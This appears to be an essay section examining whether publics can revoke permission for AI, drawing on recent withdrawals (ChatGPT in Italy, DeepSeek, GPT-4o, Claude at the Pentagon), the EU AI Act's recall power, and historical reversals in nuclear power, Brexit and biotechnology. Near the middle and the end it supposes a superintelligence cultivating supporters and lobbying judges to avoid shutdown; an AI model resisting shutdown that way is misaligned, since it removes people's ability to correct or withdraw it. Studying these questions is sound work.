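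ChatGPT may have been holding beginners back. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and people missed the errors 39% of the time. They also consider whether it was just a distraction. Today's systems are far better at programming, so a similar block would presumably harm programmers' work much more. The revised study covers only four working days, during which Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology.

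Many Italians looked for ways around the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. In their 2023 study, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured Google searches about VPNs on a scale from 0 to 100. Italian searches were about 52 points higher than expected without the block on the first working day after it, and about 21 points higher on average over the whole week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't get daily figures for VPN use itself, so nobody knows how many people succeeded.

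The Italian authority could restrict access to ChatGPT in Italy, but it had no power over the computers that ran the model, which kept serving the rest of the world. A country that withdrew its consent to a superintelligence running abroad would be in the same position.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The same authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, ten days after the release of its R1 model, again on privacy grounds. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea at the request of the country's privacy regulator, then resumed them in late April. Koreans who had already installed the app could keep using it. Australia and Taiwan banned the app from government devices.

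None of these restrictions affected R1's weights, which DeepSeek had published under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. No regulator could recall the copies people had already downloaded. American companies, including Microsoft, soon offered R1 from their own data centers. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons.

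That wasn't necessarily a failure, because the regulators were worried about personal data reaching China, and someone who ran R1 on their own computer sent no data to DeepSeek. If the regulators had considered the model itself dangerous, the same measures would have offered almost no protection.

### The model that users wanted back

Users resisted OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o much more strongly, even though OpenAI offered them a newer model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after a large number of requests from paying customers.

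*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, from nine days of that August. About 13% of the posts described depending on the model for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One student complained to OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can learn little from them about ChatGPT's users in general.

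Lai concludes that people objected partly to the way OpenAI acted, and that taking away their choice turned individual complaints into a protest about rights. This suggests an abrupt shutdown could meet more resistance than one people have had time to prepare for, although Lai's data can't show what caused the protest.

OpenAI was more careful the second time, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates people's attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

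This time OpenAI didn't give in, but the retirement has been gradual. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could keep using it through OpenAI's programming interface, and OpenAI's schedule gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the last two text versions, more than 17 months after the first attempt. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, according to the same page.

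Some users tried to build their own replacements for GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts that used a single hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu concluded that a technical successor doesn't necessarily replace what users valued in the old model.

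The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter now wanted OpenAI to publish the weights, comparing the request to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could never withdraw the model again. If a public shut down a superintelligence, people who missed it might make the same request, and granting it once would undo the shutdown.

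### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The largest withdrawal so far began with a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War (Fortune, 2026).

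According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant risk to the Defense Department's supply chain. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

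The delay conflicted with the reason for the order. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) notes that Hegseth didn't explain why a national security risk could stay in classified networks for another six months. PBS News reports that the technology was already embedded in military platforms. The department had used Claude only since 2024, but depended on it enough to keep using it after officially calling it a national security risk.

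Civilian agencies found it easier to stop. By March, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services had all confirmed they were complying, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reports that health department staff could still use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It also reports that a State Department bureau had bought $18,960 worth of Anthropic's services in February, too small a purchase to indicate deep dependence.

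The military took much longer. In June, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported nine days after the deadline that the department still hadn't finished moving its classified work. On 20 October, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after the deadline and without explaining the delay. That was about seven and a half months after the March order.

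Courts disagreed about whether the government had acted legally. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause Hegseth's decision while it heard the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 27 August, a judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked the wider measures against Anthropic as unlawful punishment. She left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

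If the court had granted the pause in April, the Pentagon might have kept Claude for months longer, so a law that authorized superintelligence should say whether a shutdown takes effect during an appeal. In refusing the pause, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). That argument helped the government remove one company's AI, but it could also be used against a public that wanted the military to stop using a superintelligence altogether.

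### Every withdrawn system had a substitute

Ordinary users who lost one of these systems could switch to another almost immediately, although the Pentagon took months.

| System | Who withdrew it | Did the withdrawal last? | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | A privacy regulator | For four weeks, with workarounds | GitHub Copilot |
| DeepSeek's app | Regulators and governments | South Korea allowed it back; the weights were always available | Other chatbots, or R1 itself |
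| GPT-4o in August 2025 | OpenAI | No, OpenAI restored it within a day | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o from February 2026 | OpenAI | So far, though the last versions run until January 2027 | Newer GPT models |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The US government | So far | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |

These withdrawals therefore show how hard it is to switch products, and doing without AI would probably be much harder. The Pentagon needed seven and a half months to switch, even though several companies wanted to take Anthropic's place. If a public prohibited all superintelligence, there would be no equal replacement, and hospitals or armies would have to fall back on weaker AI or on people.

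A public could make withdrawal easier by keeping the best earlier systems working. A licence for superintelligence might, for example, require each hospital to use the old software for some patients every month. This would cost money and look wasteful while the new system worked well, so hospital managers would probably want to drop it after a few years without problems.

The withdrawn systems were also far too weak to defend themselves as a superintelligence might. GPT-4o attracted thousands of devoted supporters without anyone planning a campaign to keep it. If a superintelligence or its operator wanted to avoid a shutdown, the superintelligence could deliberately cultivate such supporters and help them write to newspapers and judges. We can't infer how a public would cope with that from what happened with ChatGPT, R1 or Claude.

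### Doctors before and after AI

Withdrawing an AI system doesn't necessarily return people to where they were before it arrived. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot these growths. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in total.

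Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop, so the true effect could be small or very large. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower after AI was introduced.

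The drop may have happened because doctors who had got used to AI looked less carefully without it. But the study compares two periods, and anything else that changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could account for some of the drop. According to a Scimex press release, Budzyń and colleagues stress these limits and call for more research. There is also evidence in the other direction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, finds that study's results reassuring.

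If the drop was real, a public that withdrew medical AI would at first have less skilled doctors than it had before it permitted the AI. Nobody in the study stopped using AI for good, so we don't know how quickly their skill would return. A real drop would also mean that keeping trained staff isn't enough to preserve the option of withdrawal, since these doctors were trained and still working. Staff would also need regular practice without the system.

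### Europe's power to recall a model

Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict the supply of a "general-purpose" model, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT's, can perform many different tasks.

Before the European Commission acts, *Article 92* allows its AI Office to test a model, with help from independent experts and access to the source code if necessary. The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk and the provider offers to reduce it, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A company facing a recall could therefore try to negotiate a milder remedy.

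Article 93 took effect on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act became law. The Commission doesn't appear to have used it to recall any model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, that would be up to €1.5 billion. A company that expected to earn more than that by ignoring the request might choose to pay the fine.

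The power belongs to the Commission, so Europeans who turned against a model would have to persuade officials to act. Evidence of danger or lawbreaking would probably persuade them more easily than evidence that most people no longer wanted the model. Dougherty defends a stronger right, to withdraw consent without needing a reason. A recall would also apply only in the EU, and a provider that had published the weights couldn't retrieve them.

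Still, Article 93 is closer to revocable permission than anything in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. An authorization could build on it by letting a parliamentary vote or a referendum trigger a recall, and requiring the provider to show beforehand that it could carry out the recall.

### How much now depends on AI

Large technology companies are making AI commitments that can last decades. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

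A 30-year lease signed this year will run until 2056, well past the 19 years for which Jefferson thought one generation could bind another. The companies made these commitments without any public authorization for superintelligence, so a campaign to revoke a later authorization would face investors with a lot to lose from its first day. Their losses might be smaller than they claimed, because the same buildings could run weaker AI or ordinary software. That would depend largely on whether the revocation covered only superintelligence or also the computing behind it.

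Most workers depend on AI much less than these sums suggest. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% used it daily, so most employees could presumably do their jobs tomorrow without it.

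Those averages can hide dependence in a few important places. A power company might have only a dozen employees who use AI, but if they rely on it to balance the grid, switching it off could affect millions of people. The Pentagon had six months to replace Claude and missed the deadline, which suggests that even a large organization can underestimate how much it relies on a system. A government that wanted to keep the option of withdrawal could ask hospitals, banks and power companies how long they would need before they could manage without AI, then require a few of them to try working without it.

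## Historical cases in which a public reversed a permission or a refusal

Nobody voted on the withdrawals of ChatGPT or Claude, but voters and governments have taken back permission for other large, risky projects and approved some they had earlier refused. Eight of these decisions, about nuclear power, European integration and genetic engineering, give some idea of whether permission is harder to reverse than a refusal.

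The three senses of taking something back also apply to refusals. A government can repeal a ban, but it's possible that nobody will then build what the ban prohibited. If somebody eventually does, the original opportunity may be gone.

### Austria votes against a finished power station

Austria's parliament unanimously approved the country's first nuclear power station, and construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. According to the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the plant was complete and had every permit it needed by June 1978, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided to hold a referendum. The strongest argument for starting the plant was that Austria couldn't waste the money already spent on it. On 5 November, 50.47% of voters voted against it, a majority of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month.

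The Austrians revoked their permission in law and in practice at almost the same time because nobody had switched the reactor on. It had produced no waste, and no household relied on its electricity.

A second vote on superintelligence, held after testing, would come at the same stage as Austria's vote on its reactor. It would be less safe because someone could steal a finished model, whereas an idle reactor harms nobody.

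The vote didn't recover the money spent on the plant. *After the referendum*, a history of the plant, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including years of maintenance. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, the owners kept the plant and its 200 employees ready until 1985 in case the public changed its mind again. The ban allowed for that, since it permitted new steps towards nuclear power if the government consulted the citizens first.

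In March 1985, the shareholders agreed to liquidate the company. They began selling the fuel rods and other parts, and the trained staff found work elsewhere, some in Germany's nuclear industry. The owners' decision to stop paying to keep the plant ready, on which Austrians had no vote, made the refusal much harder to reverse. The Chernobyl accident a year later removed any remaining political chance of a reversal.

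If withdrawing a permission had required two-thirds of voters, the reactor would have started. Any later vote would have been about a running power station with customers and radioactive waste.

### Germany takes 21 years to leave nuclear power

Withdrawing permission was much harder for Germany, because it used nuclear power every day. Until March 2011, 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 was intended to promote nuclear power.

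The coalition that came to power in Germany after the 1998 election wanted to close the country's nuclear reactors. In June 2001, it agreed with the power companies on how much more electricity each plant could produce, according to BASE, the federal nuclear waste office. The limits amounted to about 32 years of operation per plant, and parliament wrote them into law in April 2002.

Germany's long schedule for phasing out nuclear power gave opponents of the phase-out time to win an election, and in 2010 the new government extended the plants' lives. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the government suspended the seven oldest reactors. An eighth was already off the grid. In June, parliament ended the operating licences of all eight and set fixed closing dates for the other nine.

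Russia's invasion of Ukraine reopened the debate over the phase-out. BASE's *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports that parliament let the last three plants run beyond the end of 2022, until 15 April 2023. Permission therefore ended in practice 21 years after the first law and almost 12 years after the second.

Kędzierski (2023), in *It is official*, points out that Germany's nuclear phase-out survived both stricter climate targets and the energy crisis. Germany could therefore give up a technology on which it depended heavily, but it had coal, gas, wind and imported electricity to replace it, and two decades to make the change. A public frightened by a superintelligence might not want to wait that long for the last system to be shut down.

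The power companies sued over the 2011 law. Germany's constitutional court ruled that they were owed some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. This outcome fits Dougherty's view of broken promises, since the companies got money but still had to shut down their nuclear plants.

Germany's economy ministry, BMWK (2021), estimated that reversing the 2010 extension prevented enough radioactive waste to fill about 500 storage casks. The reversal couldn't remove the waste from earlier decades, and Germany hasn't chosen a permanent site for it.

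Germany's exit from nuclear power may be hard to undo. According to BASE's *Nuclear installations in Germany*, the law no longer allows licences for building or running commercial nuclear plants. Parliament could change the law in a few weeks, but it couldn't reopen reactors that engineers had already taken apart.

### Britain leaves Europe after 41 years

In June 1975, about 67% of British voters chose to stay in the European Communities, which the country had joined two years earlier. In June 2016, about 52% voted to leave the European Union. The referendums were 41 years apart, more than two of Jefferson's nineteen-year periods, so nobody younger than 59 in 2016 could have voted in both.

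In 1975, British voters approved membership of the European Community, a group of nine countries best known as a common market. By the time they voted to leave in 2016, the electorate had changed, and the institution had become the European Union, with 28 members and powers over many more subjects. A superintelligence would probably change faster, so even people who still agreed with their original vote might find that the system was no longer the one they had approved.

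Britain formally left the European Union on 31 January 2020. *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says the withdrawal process ended only in 2023. The revocation was effective, since European law stopped applying to most of British life and the Union did not try to keep Britain in by force.

Brexit was also expensive, though economists disagree about how much it cost. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimate that by the end of 2025 it had reduced the British economy by 6% to 8% and investment by 12% to 13%. An earlier version of the paper put the loss of investment at up to 18%. Bloom and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the withdrawal process, which kept businesses uncertain for years and took up managers' time.

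China Daily (2025) reports that the government's independent forecaster puts the damage from Brexit at 4%. The economist Jessop calls the 6–8% estimate "almost entirely wrong" in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, though he doesn't claim that leaving cost nothing. The dispute is hard to settle because every estimate compares Britain with an imaginary Britain that stayed in the EU. In an economy of about £3 trillion, the difference between 4% and 8% is about £120 billion a year.

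British voters heard many warnings about the economy before the referendum, and a majority still voted to leave the European Union. So a public may withdraw its consent even when experts predict that doing so will make it poorer. Experts can also misjudge the size of the loss. Bloom and colleagues found that forecasts from around the time of the vote were fairly accurate at first but underestimated the loss over a decade.

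Leaving the European Union didn't restore the position Britain had in 1972, before it joined, and it removed some options Britain had in 2015. Britain could apply to rejoin, but every member country would have to agree, and it might not regain special terms such as the reduction in its budget contribution.

### Burkina Faso halts a mosquito project

In 2025, Burkina Faso's military government approved a release of genetically modified mosquitoes, then stopped it within two months, without a public vote on either decision. Target Malaria, the project behind the release, hopes eventually to use a gene drive, a technique that makes chosen genes spread quickly through a wild population. The mosquitoes in this release had no gene drive. Researchers had modified the males to have almost exclusively male offspring, and male mosquitoes don't bite.

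Two national agencies and an ethics committee approved the release in July, and Target Malaria says the communities at its field sites also agreed. On 11 August, the team released 16,000 genetically modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025).

The authorities sealed the project's facilities a week later. The research ministry announced that it had halted all activities across the country and would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. Local campaigners had opposed the release. The ministry ended the project despite the villages' agreement. Work had been under way for more than a decade, since 2012, according to The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row*.

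Legal and effective revocation were both very quick. The ministry said that technical services had carefully dealt with the released mosquitoes, but it seems unlikely that anyone could have caught all 16,000. Any that remained mattered less because nothing was driving the modified gene through the wild population, so the gene should become rarer with each generation and eventually disappear.

If the released insects had carried a gene drive, they would have kept breeding and spreading the gene after the laboratories were sealed, possibly into neighbouring countries that had never approved it. Of these cases, such a release is the closest parallel to publishing model weights. The researchers instead tested a version that would die out, so the government could still change its mind after the release. Developers of superintelligence would need some equivalent, such as a trial in one guarded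 data center with a copy that stops working unless someone renews its permission.

The halt could lead to more malaria deaths. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* reports close to 30,000 malaria deaths a year in Burkina Faso. One small trial wouldn't have prevented them. But if the finished technology would work, far more people could die because of a long delay than the trial put at risk. A later government could restart the research, but this wouldn't help anyone who had died in the meantime.

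### A city and a government lift their pauses

Some refusals have ended quickly. In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about what might escape. On 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported soon afterwards. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment.

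In September, the council extended the moratorium for another three months. The Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, called the extension "very important but largely symbolic", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*. He also complained that the building Harvard had chosen was full of ants that he thought nobody could get rid of.

Meanwhile, at the City of Cambridge's request, a citizens' board studied whether research at the second-highest level of containment could harm public health. Its members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury. In December, they agreed that the research should go ahead under national safety guidelines and some extra local rules.

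The council made those rules law in February 1977, seven months after its original 5–4 vote. This time the vote was unanimous. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, supported the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance required each institution to write a manual of its procedures.

Permission for research didn't settle whether companies could use recombinant DNA in manufacturing. When companies became interested in doing so, the council revived the board to study the question separately (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). A licence for superintelligence could work the same way, with one decision about laboratory use and another before the system was used in hospitals or government.

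Cambridge lost very little by waiting. Scientists elsewhere continued the experiments it had forbidden, so the city could learn from them, and it later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. A worldwide refusal of superintelligence would leave nobody elsewhere to learn from.

The US government's pause on certain virus research lasted longer, from 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017. It stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" studies, which can make viruses such as influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous in order to learn about them. The pause followed safety incidents at federal laboratories, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the end of the pause.

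A framework for reviewing each risky proposal replaced the pause. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some scientists planned to resume their experiments, while other experts thought the framework left important questions open, including how to publish dangerous results responsibly. The argument continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

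This was a weaker refusal than Cambridge's, because it withheld federal money and left privately funded research legal. No public voted on it either. Still, the same government refused, permitted and refused again within eleven years, which it could do because researchers needed its money throughout. A company that could pay for its own superintelligence would be harder to pause in this way.

### Italy returns to nuclear power on paper

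Italy has reversed its position on nuclear power in both directions. It had working nuclear plants when it held a referendum on 8 November 1987, the year after Chernobyl. About 80% of voters backed repealing the laws on the ballot, according to *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum* (Vinciguerra, 2026), and the country closed its plants within about three years.

The three nuclear questions concerned who could choose sites when regions failed to, payments to towns that hosted plants, and whether the state electricity company could join nuclear projects abroad. None asked whether to close a power station, so the results alone would not have required an operator to shut one down. Politicians still took the answers as a rejection of nuclear power, and they were probably right about the public mood. A public that wanted the power to stop superintelligence by referendum would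 have to make sure the law allowed that question on the ballot.

A later Italian government tried to bring nuclear power back, but in a referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94% of those who voted rejected its plan. On 23 September 2026, nearly 39 years after the first referendum and 15 years after the second, the Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law intended to permit nuclear power again.

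Even now, nobody can start building nuclear plants. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law only instructs the government to write detailed rules within 12 months, and doesn't authorize any plants or choose any sites. The government wants to finish the rules by the end of 2026 and expects the first plants in 2033 or 2034, according to il Giornale's *Ddl Nucleare, mercoledì atteso l’ok definitivo* (2026).

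If that forecast is right, Italy will have gone more than 40 years without nuclear power of its own. Euronews' *Italia, ok definitivo al nucleare* (2026) also mentions the uncertainty over referendums, so voters may still stop the return as they did in 2011. Parliament lifted a refusal that voters had imposed directly, and some Italians will presumably want to vote on it again.

Italy could therefore reverse its refusal, but only very slowly. Its original withdrawal is also still incomplete, because the waste from the old plants has no permanent site. No community in the areas that experts judged suitable has volunteered to take it.

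### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, from the country's biosafety committee (SECB), says that parliament has extended the moratorium several times, most recently in June 2025, and that it now runs until the end of 2030. By then it will have lasted 25 years.

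Switzerland's moratorium on genetic engineering in agriculture was originally meant to allow time for research. In 2009, the government proposed the first extension so that a national research programme could finish its work, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. The programme reported in 2012 and found no environmental or health risks specific to genetic engineering, but Parliament extended the moratorium again.

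That looks like the "permaban" Bostrom fears. But elected politicians have continued to support the refusal. The lower house passed the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, and Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against it. Like the laws Jefferson wanted, the moratorium would have lapsed if parliament hadn't kept renewing it.

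Their reasons may have changed. The plant breeder Bruno Studer writes for ETH Zurich, in *When will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), that people in the 1990s argued mainly about health and the environment, but now argue more about patents, market concentration and consumers' freedom to choose. More safety research wouldn't address those concerns. Evidence that superintelligence was controllable might persuade people who feared an accident, but not people who objected to who would own it.

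Switzerland's ban on genetically modified crops still allows field trials and imports of approved modified food and animal feed, so researchers can keep studying the crops and consumers can still buy the products. This probably reduces the pressure to lift the ban. If people expected superintelligence to cure diseases, the pressure to lift a ban on it would be much greater, unless they could import the cures.

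In June 2026, the European Union eased its rules for some gene-edited plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The Swiss government had been planning its own law on new breeding methods, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*. Studer, whose field would benefit, thinks Switzerland is missing an opportunity.

Opponents of genetic engineering also saw their proposal for stricter protection fail in June 2026. Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026) reports their claim that at least 5,000 signatures disappeared during an official recount.

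### Is a yes harder to reverse than a no?

The first column of numbers in the table shows the time from the original decision to the vote or law that reversed it. The second shows the time from that reversal to its practical effect.

| Decision | Years until reversal | Years until it took practical effect | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria builds a nuclear plant (1972) | 6 | 0, since the plant never ran | The money spent on it |
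| Germany permits nuclear power (1959) | 42 | 21 | Radioactive waste |
| Britain votes to stay in Europe (1975) | 41 | 3.6 to leave, about 7 to finish | Lost income and its old terms of membership |
| Burkina Faso approves a mosquito release (2025) | Less than 0.2 | 0 | The release of 16,000 insects |
| Cambridge halts some DNA research (1976) | 0.6 | Little or none | Months of delayed research |
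| The US stops funding some virus research (2014) | 3.2 | Varied, since each risky project needed a review | Three years of delayed research |
| Italy rejects nuclear power (1987) | 39 | 7 or 8, if the government is right | Decades without the plants it closed |
| Switzerland bans modified crops (2005) | Not reversed after 21 | Not applicable | Harvests that farmers might have had |

The time taken to reverse a decision doesn't by itself distinguish the permissions from the refusals. Italy took almost as long to lift its refusal as Britain took to withdraw its permission, and Austria reversed its decision faster than either. Italy and Switzerland are difficult cases for the claim that a public can always say yes later.

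The decisions differ more clearly in what they left behind. Germany's permission, later withdrawn, left long-lived radioactive waste. The refusals mostly delayed benefits such as research results or electricity. Those delays can still cause serious and permanent harm. If Italy burned gas in place of uranium, for instance, nobody can undo the harm the smoke did to people's lungs.

In the cases where a public reversed a permission, how much people had already built around the technology seems to matter more than how old the decision was. Austria and Burkina Faso stopped a technology at or near its beginning, so they needed no replacement, while Germany and Britain were undoing decades of investment and habit. This supports putting the strictest checks on superintelligence before general use and keeping the first uses small.

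The refusals that ended quickly were narrow in scope and had a body responsible for deciding what should happen next. Switzerland's refusal also had a deadline and a research programme, yet it persisted. Such features ensure that someone reconsiders a refusal, but they don't guarantee that it will end.

Three of the four refusals were lifted, but that proportion would mean very little in a calculation of the value of waiting. I chose these cases because they are well known and because most of them ended in a reversal, and a different choice would have given a different proportion. Sweden, for example, held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, after which its parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010. Sweden closed some, dropped the deadline, and still runs six. There are also many permissions, such as the one for private cars, that hardly any public has seriously tried to withdraw.

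The public made only some of these decisions directly. Voters withdrew permission in Austria and Britain and imposed refusals in Italy and Switzerland. Elsewhere, parliaments, councils or ministries decided. The cases are therefore better evidence of what states can reverse than of what a majority can force its state to reverse.

The states also kept the power to enforce their decisions. Germany's electric utilities could sue and lobby, but they couldn't run a reactor against the will of a government that had the police, the courts and control of the grid. Reactors couldn't help the utilities argue their case, as a superintelligence might. If a superintelligence had taken over much of the work of government, or if officials needed it to stay in office, a public might have nobody to carry out a similar decision.

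None of these governments had to recall something that was already multiplying out of control. The mosquitoes, crops, viruses and engineered microbes could reproduce, but the authorities restricted them while they were still in laboratories or small trials, or before farmers planted them. Reactors can't reproduce, so inspectors could visit all 17 in Germany and see that they were off. Germany could also close its reactors while France kept its own running. The French reactors might pose some risk to Germans, but they gave France no power to rule them. If a country shut down its superintelligence while a neighbor kept one, the neighbor might gain that power.
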